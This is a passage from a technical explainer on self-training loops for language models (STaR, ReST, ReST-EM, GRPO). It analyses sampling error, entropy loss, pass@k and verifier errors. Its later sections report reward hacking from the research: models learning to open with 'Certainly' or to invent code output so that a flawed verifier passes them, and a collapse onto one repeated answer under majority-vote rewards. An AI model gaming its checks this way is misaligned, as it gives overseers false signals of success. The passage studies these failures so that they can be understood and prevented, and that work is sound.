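Suppose each round of the three-output example draws 32 outputs, weights them by reward and fits the model exactly to the result. In 72% of runs, the first batch contains no C. An exact fit then gives C a probability of zero and no later round can sample it, so the loop can at best converge to B and a reward of 0.8. In 3% of runs, the first batch contains only A's, and the model outputs only A from then on.

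A batch needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of including an output with probability $p$, which is 300 samples for a probability of 1% and three million for one in a million. Finite sampling can therefore miss some rare exploits that exact rounds would eventually make dominant. It is less likely to miss a trick that works on many prompts, such as writing the expected test results into a program, because every prompt is another chance for the trick to appear. Singh and colleagues' 7,500 problems yield 240,000 solutions per round. A trick found in one solution in a million would have a 21% chance of appearing in a given round, and about an even chance over three rounds. The largest of the public translation datasets that Gulcehre and colleagues generated has 890 million samples, so a trick that rare would appear about 890 times.

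Whole prompts drop out in the same way. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time supplies no training data in 72% of rounds, even with 32 attempts per round. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. In ReST, using a single threshold for every sentence can leave the harder sentences without data. Gulcehre and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each sentence, set at a percentile of that sentence's scores. The rewards were generally similar, so the missing sentences seem to have done little harm on that task.

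Fine-tuning usually doesn't fit the batch exactly, so an output that the batch missed keeps some probability and may appear in a later one. But the sampler can exclude outputs entirely. Singh and colleagues drew each token from only the 40 most probable candidates, so no number of attempts would produce a solution that needs a lower-ranked token.

### Sampling at a low temperature

The theorems also assume that the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours outputs that are already common. Singh and colleagues used 0.7 and Gulcehre and colleagues 0.8. For a single choice, sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling, so an otherwise exact round becomes

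$$p_{t+1}(y)\propto p_t(y)^{1/T}\,w(y)$$

Each round now applies the power again, which can reverse the outcome. In the three-output example, A starts with a lead of 4.5 nats over C. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the lead to 6.4 nats, and weighting by reward then subtracts 0.7 nats, leaving 5.7. The lead keeps growing each round, so the loop converges to A, the worst of the three outputs, even with unlimited samples. C can overtake A only if A starts less than about five times as probable as C.

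A yes/no filter removes every wrong answer at any temperature, but sampling at a temperature below 1 makes the most common correct answer more probable relative to the others. If one correct solution starts out twice as probable as another, at a temperature of 0.7 it becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other after one round and 7.5 times after three. A yes/no filter is therefore idempotent only at a temperature of 1. In real text the temperature acts on each token separately, so the figures would differ, but every token choice sharpens in the same way.

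When Gulcehre and colleagues trained on all the generated translations without filtering them, the average reward on the German-to-English benchmark rose from 70.9 to 71.9. Sharpening could explain this one-point gain, but so could the additional training.

### Drift without selection

Sampling error reduces variety even at a temperature of 1 and with equal weights. Suppose that every output to a prompt passes, and that the next model copies the frequencies in a batch of $n$ samples exactly. Let $D$ be the probability that two independent outputs from the model differ. Two outputs from the next model trace back to the same training example with probability $1/n$, and in that case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate examples, which differ with probability $D$. On average,

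$$D_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)D_t$$

With 32 samples, $D$ halves in 22 rounds. With ten, the maximum number of correct solutions per problem that Singh and colleagues kept, it halves in seven. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. If it continues, a single output eventually remains by chance, not selection, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its probability under the base model.

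The result of Huang and colleagues on self-distillation covers the same effect when training takes gradient steps instead of fitting each batch exactly. Each step makes $m$ outputs sampled from the current model slightly more probable:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_k}(y_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The average step is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

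$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

The parameters therefore form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its current value. Each step still moves the parameters randomly, with variance $\eta^2 F/m$, where the Fisher information $F$ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the parameters.

The last part of the argument concerns entropy, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, a standard measure of how varied the outputs are. Suppose that entropy, as a function of the parameters, curves downward like the top of a hill. A random step then loses more entropy in one direction than the opposite step gains, so the average falls. If $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature, the theorem states

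$$\mathbb{E}[H_{k+1}]\le H_k-\frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}\,F$ is the Fisher information added up over all parameters. Larger batches and smaller steps slow the decline per step.

The cur​vature condition limits where the theorem applies. For example, if a model chooses between two answers with a single parameter, the logarithm of their odds, its entropy curves downward only while both answers have probabilities between 18% and 82%. Outside that range, the same noise slightly raises the expected entropy. The theorem therefore covers individual steps that start where the condition holds, and does not by itself guarantee that entropy declines over a whole training run. The exact-fit calculation doesn't need this condition because the probabilities themselves stay constant on average.

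In Huang and colleagues' experiments with the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K, entropy rose and fell from step to step but trended downward. They also tested a version that makes every sampled output less probable. The theorem's prediction is the same for this version because the average step is still zero, although one would expect variety to increase, since common outputs appear most often and lose the most probability. Entropy was likely to rise on any given step, but the occasional falls were large. These were single-seed runs, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its size.

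The same mechanism may contribute to the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods commonly subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples, to reduce noise in the updates. Huang and colleagues compared updates with and without a baseline and found that entropy fell less with one, while training rewards ended up similar.

### When lower entropy is harmless

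Entropy can also fall because the model has stopped making mistakes. For a pass/fail reward and a success rate $\rho$, Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts:

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-\rho)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part, $h(\rho)$, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, which is at most 0.69 nats. The other two parts measure the variety among correct answers and among wrong ones, each weighted by how often such answers occur. In the experiments, the wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones.

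Suppose the correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and the wrong ones 60. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, the model's total entropy falls by about a third, from 48.6 to 32.6 nats, but its correct answers are as varied as before. An exact round with a yes/no filter has this effect. To find out whether the loop is losing useful variety, developers therefore have to measure the entropy of the correct answers separately.

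### What other prompts can teach

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning a method on one problem can raise the probability of a solution to another problem, even if no batch contained that solution. Finite samples are therefore less restrictive than they look when each prompt is treated on its own.

STaR's arithmetic experiment is an extreme case. Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-J to add two numbers of one to five digits while writing out each step. With only worked examples in the prompt, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones, so one greedy attempt per problem would supply very little data on long sums. Yet after 16 rounds the overall accuracy was 89.5%. Adding digits and carrying work the same way at every length, so a model can learn the procedure for long sums from short ones. STaR's hints also contributed by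 giving the model worked solutions to sums it had failed, and accuracy rose especially quickly with these hints.

Singh and colleagues found that a single round of ReST-EM on just 1,000 MATH questions significantly improved PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used. They also grouped MATH questions by how often the base model solved them. Success rates rose even for the hardest group, which the base model had solved less than 25% of the time, but the gains were largest for questions it had solved 25% to 75% of the time.

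Generalization does not fully make up for missing prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained the smaller PaLM 2-S on solutions written by PaLM 2-L, it did better than when it trained on its own solutions, which they think is likely because the larger model had solved more of the training questions. Generalization also spreads whatever the filter accepts, including false positives, so a trick that passes on one prompt can become common on prompts whose own batches never contained it.

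### STaR, ReST and ReST-EM round by round

The original experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed their scores. The experiments are still useful for showing how the gains changed from one round to the next.

| Method and task | Model | Samples per prompt | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, addition | GPT-J | 1, plus a retry with a hint | Two-digit sums under 1% before training; 89.5% over all lengths after 16 rounds |
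| STaR, CommonsenseQA | GPT-J | 1, plus a retry with a hint | 36.6% before training; 72.5% at best |
| ReST, German to English | Small translation model | 100 | Reward of 70.9 before training, 77.8 after one Grow step, 83.1 after two |
| ReST, English to Chinese web text | Larger translation model | 1,000 | Second Grow step adds 0.8 points of reward |
| ReST-EM, MATH | PaLM 2-L | 32 | 41.0% after round 2, 41.9% after round 3 |
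| ReST-EM, APPS | PaLM 2-S* | 64 | Most of the gain in round 1; lower in round 2 |

Zelikman and colleagues stopped each run when its performance levelled off. A model trained on addition without written reasoning reached 76.3% accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within half a percentage point of a fine-tuned model 30 times the size of GPT-J.

On the German-to-English task, ReST's reward kept rising with further Grow steps, but Gulcehre and colleagues found that people rated the translations best after only one. Choosing the number of rounds by reward can therefore result in too many rounds by the human standard that the reward is supposed to represent.

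With ReST-EM, the test score on MATH kept rising, but the gains after the first round were small. On APPS, more rounds lowered the scores on both the APPS test set and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly on both tasks. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting and point out that APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

The last gain on MATH, 0.9 points, is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues ran each experiment only once. When they varied the number of training questions, 4,000 gave a slightly lower score than 2,000, which they attribute to chance variation between runs. A difference of about a point between rounds could also be due to chance.

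### Filtering compared with policy gradients

If sampling noise and lost variety limit these loops, a natural question is whether policy gradients avoid the problem. At the start of a round, the methods are closer than their names suggest. Suppose that developers try a prompt up to $K$ times and fine-tune on the first correct answer. With a success rate of $\rho$, the expected gradient for that prompt is

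$$\frac{1-(1-\rho)^K}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho$$

With $K=1$, this is the ordinary policy gradient. Huang and colleagues give the same formula for a reinforcement-learning objective from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Tajwar and colleagues. Using 32 attempts multiplies the ordinary gradient by 27 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, but by only 1.1 for one that it solves 90% of the time. The number of attempts per prompt can therefore affect training on hard problems more than the choice between filtering and a policy gradient does.

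The methods diverge as training continues because a policy gradient method keeps drawing new samples and, with a baseline, directly lowers the probability of failed answers.

No method has consistently performed best in experiments. In Gulcehre and colleagues' German-to-English comparison, PPO reached a reward of 71.6 and ReST 77.8 after one Grow step. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, a possible sign that it was exploiting the reward model, while ReST's stayed the same. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, PPO ended up more accurate than expert iteration. Shu and colleagues' weighted fine-tuning slightly outperformed GRPO, but on single runs. The comparisons differ in model, task and amount of data, and none varies only the training rule.

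### More solutions or the same ones more often

A self-training loop can raise accuracy by finding solutions to new problems or by solving problems more reliably when the model could already solve them sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If the success rate on a problem is $\rho$, pass@k is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. A benchmark score averages this over all problems.

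Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and a trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But average pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, falls from 93% to 50%, because the base model usually solves the second problem within 100 attempts and the trained model never does.

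With a yes/no filter, repeated exact rounds raise every positive success rate on the training prompts toward 100%, so pass@k rises for every $k$. A fall in pass@k on these prompts is therefore evidence of missing samples, limited capacity or interference between prompts, not of the convergence that the theorems describe.

Rejection sampling with several attempts even aims at pass@k, in a sense. The gradient formula above belongs to the objective

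$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

which includes pass@1 at full weight, pass@2 at half weight and so on up to $K$. A single attempt per prompt leaves only pass@1. This gives developers a reason to spend samples on hard prompts even when most of those samples will fail.

Singh and colleagues found no loss of this kind. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model for every $k$ they tested, although the lead was typically largest at $k=1$. Accuracy on MATH under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 64 samples, also rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. Singh and colleagues caution that the method may not close the gap between one attempt and many.

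Longer training can give a different result. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO for 20 passes over MATH and measured pass@k on other problem sets. Without a KL penalty, the model did best on problems similar to its training data, but its performance collapsed on much harder ones, such as the Apex 2025 set. On those harder problems, a penalty that preserved the relative probabilities of correct answers gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier reports that reinforcement learning reduced diversity and pass@k, by Tajwar and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues in the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Huang and colleagues argue that shifting probability from wrong to correct answers is not enough to explain those losses.

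These findings don't necessarily conflict. ReST-EM ran for at most a few rounds and restarted from the base model each time, while the GRPO run updated the same small model for 20 epochs. A controlled test would apply both methods to one model and compare them at equal accuracy.

Pass@k also has limits as a measure of what training adds. A rise at moderate $k$ does not prove that the model has acquired new solutions, since the base model may be able to find the same ones with far more attempts. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of solving it. Pass@k also measures only how many problems a model can solve, so a model that has memorized one correct solution per problem gets a perfect score. The entropy of a model's correct answers measures how varied its solutions are.

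### Saturation and easy-to-hard curricula

Liu and colleagues explain why a loop with finite data should speed up at first and then level off. A better model passes the filter more often, so the next model has more accepted answers to learn from. For pass/fail rewards and without some small correction terms, their guarantee for the next round's expected reward is

$$V_{t+1}\ge 1-\gamma-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{V_t}}$$

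The constant $\kappa$ shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of questions per round. The constant $\gamma$ limits the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average.

With $\kappa=0.2$ and $\gamma=0$, a model that starts at 5% accuracy is guaranteed to reach at least 11% after one round, then 38%, 68% and 76% after the next three. The guarantee levels off at 77% because each round fits a new finite dataset and makes new errors. It rises only if the starting accuracy is between 4.4% and 77%. Using four times as many questions halves $\kappa$ and widens this range to 1.0–89%.

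These figures describe a lower bound, so a model that starts below the range may still improve, and one above it need not get worse. The constant $\gamma$ can matter more than the number of questions. If the model has almost no chance of solving a third of the questions, as may have been true of the unsolved third of MATH, the guarantee can never exceed 67%, however many questions the developers add. Generalization could help the model solve those questions, but the theorem assumes a fixed $\gamma$ for every model that training produces.

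One possible remedy is to begin with easier questions. Using the same number of rounds for each, Liu and colleagues compare an easy-to-hard curriculum, which trains on one difficulty level per round, with an equal mixture of all levels in every round. The curriculum helps in the early rounds because easy questions produce more accepted answers, and the model has already improved when it starts the harder level.

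In one example, there are two difficulty levels, the initial average success rate is 5%, $\kappa=0.2$, and the success rate is always 1.25 times as high on the easy level. The simplified bound then guarantees an average of 38% after two rounds on the mixture, and 48% after one easy round followed by one hard round. But if the ratio between the levels could be anything from 1.1 to 2.5, the curriculum's guarantee drops to 12%, because an easy round may then leave the model poorly prepared for the hard one. Liu and colleagues accordingly find that curricula need a moderate separation between levels, enough samples and a suitable initial model.

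The model with the higher guarantee may not perform better, since both models could end up well above their bounds. The theorem also assumes that the difficulty ratios hold for every model during training. If the easy level must always be at least 1.25 times as rewarding as the hard one, accuracy on the hard level can never exceed 80%. This assumption is plausible early in training but less so near the end. Liu and colleagues report that simulations and experiments on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems and a synthetic graph task are consistent with their conditions.

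### What a plateau can mean

A flat test score can have several explanations, and under some of them further training would help. The table lists measurements that could support each explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy on training prompts | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Steady, near the best available reward | Larger batches change nothing |
| Overfitting | Still rising | Accuracy on new prompts stays flat or falls |
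| Lost diversity | Steady, with some prompts unsolved | With many attempts, the base model solves prompts that the trained model no longer can |
| Prompts without successes | Steady, with some prompts unsolved | Neither model solves them in the usual number of attempts, but hints or more samples produce successes |
| Shrinking training steps | Steady | A higher learning rate restarts progress |

By these measures, ReST-EM had not converged on either task. Training accuracy was still rising when the APPS test score fell, which suggests overfitting, and a gap between training and test accuracy was also opening on MATH. Collecting new problems would help more than running more rounds on the old ones. STaR without hints stalls on the questions it never solves, which more attempts per question might fix but more rounds would not.

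Lost diversity is the hardest of these problems to detect, because accuracy can keep rising while diversity falls. The earliest sign is a drop in the entropy of correct answers. This drop is harmless for a developer who needs only one good answer per prompt, until the model also loses the unusual approaches that harder prompts require. Developers can test for that loss directly by measuring pass@k on problems harder than those in the training set.

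The training schedule can also produce a plateau. In a 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to predict human ratings of text. Over five rounds, accuracy with STaR sampling and with prompt posterior sampling rose and then levelled off. Prompt posterior sampling again did best, although this time its rationales were longer than STaR's, not shorter. But the learning rate also fell steadily, to a tenth of its initial value by the last round. Smaller updates would flatten the curve even if the model still had something to learn. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would show how much of the plateau comes from the schedule.

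## When the filter accepts wrong outputs

The convergence theorems apply to the weights a filter actually gives, even if these differ from what the developers meant to reward. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers gives those answers positive weight, and repeated rounds can then select for them. The damage depends largely on whether the verifier's mistakes vary from one check to the next.

### A noisy verifier is a graded reward

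Some verifiers answer only yes or no but can give different verdicts on the same output. Human raters do this, as do unreliable software tests and language models that act as judges. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ passes a check. An exact round then multiplies the probability of $y$ by $a(y)$, so by the closed form for repeated rounds

$$p_t(y)\propto p_0(y)\,a(y)^t$$

An output's chance of passing the filter therefore acts as a graded reward. Repeating the filter now changes the distribution each time, and the loop converges to the outputs most likely to pass, which may be wrong.

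Suppose that sound answers pass 95% of the time and a flawed but persuasive kind passes 99% of the time. The base model writes one persuasive flawed answer for every 50 sound ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, so the flawed kind draws level after

$$\frac{\log 50}{\log(0.99/0.95)}=\frac{3.912}{0.0412}\approx 95\text{ rounds}$$

Real models also make ordinary mistakes that a verifier usually catches. In the table, these mistakes make up 49% of the base model's answers, and the verifier accepts 5% of them.

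| Round | Sound | Persuasive but flawed | Ordinary mistakes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.01% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0 | 95.5% |
| 95 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0 | 97.0% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0 | 98.9% |

True accuracy peaks in round 3 and then falls, but the pass rate keeps rising, so developers who watched only the pass rate would miss the decline.

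Few real loops run for 95 rounds, but the crossover comes much sooner when the pass rates differ more. If the verifier rejected half of the sound answers, perhaps because their methods were unusual, the flawed kind would overtake them in round 6. Extra checks don't solve the problem. Requiring two independent passes squares both pass rates and brings the crossover forward to round 48. Taking the majority of three verdicts delays it to round 561, but the flawed kind still passes more often and eventually dominates.

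### When noise only slows learning

Random mistakes are much less harmful when every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case for GRPO. Their result depends on Youden's index, $J$, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the model's share of wrong answers, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

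$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. The size of $J$ affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, and the model switched from learning to unlearning at $J=0$, as predicted.

Exact filtering has the same threshold, because each round multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones. Even with a weak verifier that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, ten exact rounds average out the noise and raise accuracy from 50% to 98%.

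With several kinds of wrong answer, $J$ can change sign during training. In the table's example, it starts at 0.88, falls to 0.63 after one round and 0.06 after two, and reaches −0.03 after three. By then the loop has removed the mistakes the verifier could catch, so almost all the remaining wrong answers are persuasive. Testing the verifier on the base model's outputs would not have revealed this change.

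### Consistent blind spots

A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on a given output, so it acts as a fixed threshold. If it accepts every sound answer and every persuasive flawed one, 2% of the accepted answers are flawed after any number of exact rounds. It accepts more flawed answers than the noisy verifier, which rejected 1% of them, but repetition doesn't increase their share.

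The effect of a 99% pass rate therefore depends on whether the model can learn to avoid the failures. If 99% of the flawed answers always pass and the rest never do, the first round removes the failures and later rounds have nothing left to select. In practice, though, a model may be unable to tell which answers of a given kind will pass. It then learns to write more answers of that kind, including ones that fail, so the difference in pass rates between kinds can compound even with a deterministic verifier.

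A blind spot also affects some prompts far more than others. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's accuracy on the problem, $\epsilon$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $\rho$ the overall pass rate. Suppose the verifier accepts all right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 2% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model solves the problem only 1% of the time, 66% are wrong.

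Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for the paper also found that these answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how common these errors were. This weakens the case for making many extra attempts at hard problems, because the training data they add is the least reliable.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR's filter checks only final answers, so it accepts faulty rationales that reach the right answer. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that hints make this problem worse, and a multiple-choice question with five options shows why. Suppose half of the model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the other half are faulty and lead to a random option. Without a hint, a fifth of the faulty rationales pass, and they make up 17% of the accepted ones. With a hint that reveals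 the answer, the model can attach that answer to any rationale, so faulty rationales can pass as easily as sound ones.

Even without hints, the filter reduces the share of faulty rationales only in the first round. After one exact round, the model follows every surviving rationale with the correct answer, so all of them pass and the faulty share stays at 17%. On a yes-or-no question, it would be 33%. Free-form numerical answers are harder to guess correctly. Faulty reasoning lowers accuracy on new questions, where it again leads to the right answer only by chance.

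### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with reinforcement learning on sums of decimal numbers. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or rejecting 50% of right ones, delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Rejecting right answers written in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

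Systematic false positives did lasting damage:

- When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.
- When it accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word. They still reasoned mostly correctly, but accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with the perfect verifier.
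- When the keyword was "python", the models wrote code, invented its output and gave that as the answer. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

Collapse could occur even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The single-prompt theory doesn't predict this. It probably happens because prompts share parameters, and a keyword works on every prompt and is easier to learn than arithmetic.

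### The price of false positives in filtered training

Egashira and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much verifier errors reduce the gains from filtered fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own solutions to APPS programming problems, varying how many were correct. After one round, the success rate on new problems rose by 7.4 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, 3.6 points when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain was therefore roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions. These results are averages over 23 training seeds, which makes them much more reliable than the single-run comparisons common in this literature.

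False negatives do almost no harm. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem and filled their places in the training set from those that remained, the success rate fell by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. A strict verifier is therefore better for this kind of loop, as long as enough solutions pass to fill the training set.

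False negatives mattered more with GRPO, which also makes rejected answers less probable. During training, 61% of the model's solutions were correct when the verifier rejected a quarter of the correct ones, compared with 70% when it made no errors. The results on new problems were too uncertain to show whether the two kinds of error had different effects.

These experiments measure the immediate harm from wrong data, not how wrong data accumulates. Zhou and colleagues deliberately inserted failed attempts as the wrong solutions, and nothing made these more likely to pass in later rounds.

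### Better models, more convincing mistakes

A fixed verifier may also become less reliable as the model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to judge solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate was similar across the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are different models, so the result only suggests what would happen to one model during self-training.

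When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong ones and GPT-4.1 only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct solutions, since it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because they study systems that use a more expensive model to replace each rejected answer. For filtered fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that accepting fewer wrong solutions is worth losing some correct ones.

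Rajput and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the stronger model's corrections. The verifier's estimate of the system's error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds. This was a single run of a different loop, in which accepted answers did not become training data. It still shows why developers need an independent check, since any measurement that relies on the verifier will miss the errors the verifier misses.

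### Selecting for confidence in images

Filtering with a reward that accurately measures what it was designed to measure can also change something the developers meant to leave alone. Ferbach and colleagues showed this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user compared them in groups and kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. The rewards came from a separate classifier with 92% accuracy.

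In the first experiment, the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, and after ten rounds the model produced almost only airplanes. In the second, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The average reward rose as intended, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

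Small differences in average confidence between classes are enough for this. In the first experiment, Ferbach and colleagues multiplied the reward by 5. If one class then averages 95% confidence and another 90%, with little variation within each, choosing among very many images multiplies the ratio of the first class to the second by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28, per round. After ten exact rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 12. In the experiment, mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even.

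### Majority answers as labels

When the correct answers aren't known, developers can treat the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 solutions per problem and received a reward for each one whose answer matched the most common one.

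At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with true answers, and it peaked at roughly double the base model's. But on a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Agreement among its solutions, which training was meant to increase, rose sharply at the same time.

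Exact rounds on separate prompts would not produce that collapse. If 40% of the solutions to a problem give the right answer and 35% give the most common wrong one, filtering by majority makes the model always right on that problem after one round, and always wrong if the percentages are reversed. In both cases, the model ends up giving the base model's majority answer to each problem. Giving a single answer to every problem is a shortcut only when the problems share parameters, because the model can then get the full reward on all of them by learning one simple rule.

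Two other results fit this explanation. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of a competition, the model settled on one answer to each and accuracy did not collapse. When they used the base model's majority answers as fixed labels, training on the large set remained stable and performed about as well as training with changing labels had before the collapse. Giving the same answer to every problem gets little reward under fixed labels, because different problems have different labels. The fixed labels still contain the base model's errors, but the model can't change them to match its own behaviour.

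### Curation by adversaries

People who select outputs may also have goals that conflict with the developers'. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' theory to this case. Let a fraction $\phi$ of the choices follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the ordinary users' reward $r$. With many images to choose from, one round gives

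$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

Wei and Zhang show that if $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ are positively correlated in every round, the average of $e^{r}$ keeps rising toward its maximum. They cannot guarantee this if the correlation is negative.

The loop can then settle on a mixture. Suppose ordinary users give one of two images ten times the weight of the other, while adversaries have the opposite preference and make 20% of the choices. The formula leads to a stable split of 87% to 13%. The less popular image remains because adversaries choose it disproportionately often when it is rare, which offsets its losses among ordinary users.

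In experiments on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang assumed that users ranked the classes in a fixed order, then flipped 20% of the preference labels. With random flips, the model still produced a reasonable share of the favoured classes, although results varied between runs. With flips chosen to do the most damage, it mostly produced the least-favoured classes, and the average user reward fell over the rounds. Image quality stayed about the same, so checking it would not have exposed the manipulation. Adding real images moved the class proportions toward those of the real data, but did not realign the model with the users' preferences.

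### When the verifier is sound

Developers want the model to converge on maximum reward when only correct outputs can pass the filter. Formal proof checking comes closest to meeting that condition. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a machine-readable proof against fixed logical rules, so an invalid proof passes only if the checker has a bug. Keeping the model close to the base model would then preserve failures without protecting against false positives. All valid proofs get the same reward, so exact rounds of filtering and fine-tuning also preserve the base model's variety among them. The remaining risk is a mistranslated theorem, because a valid proof of it still passes.

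Gains from self-training can shrink even with a perfect verifier. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran a STaR-style loop on tasks with an exact checker and counted how many of 200 tasks the model solved in at least one of eight attempts. Averaged over four training runs, the first round added 7.2 easy tasks and the second added 1.9. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8.

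In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote complete computer game projects, and a filter kept those that launched without errors in the game engine. Over three rounds of filtering and training, the launch rate on unfamiliar kinds of games rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A looser check accepted 887 of 888 projects, only 73 of which launched cleanly, and one round of training on the accepted projects brought no improvement.

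A game can launch without following its instructions. According to a judge that played no part in training, the number of projects that launched and followed their instructions rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, so the loop improved more than launching, the property it selected for. But if these figures are comparable with the launch rates, the share of launching games that followed their instructions fell from about 57% to 34%.

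## Keeping the loop close to the base model

When a filter makes mistakes, every further round selects for them again. Developers commonly restrain the model by penalizing its distance from the base model, adding base-model samples to the training data, or stopping after a few rounds. All three reduce the short-run change, but only some arrangements limit the selection that builds up over many rounds.

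### Two penalties in one round

A KL penalty toward the latest model limits each step, while one toward the base model fixes the target. To see which of them matters when a loop has both, let each round maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-b_1\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)-b_0\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Both penalties contain the term $\log p$, so they combine into one. The solution blends the two reference models and tilts the result by the reward:

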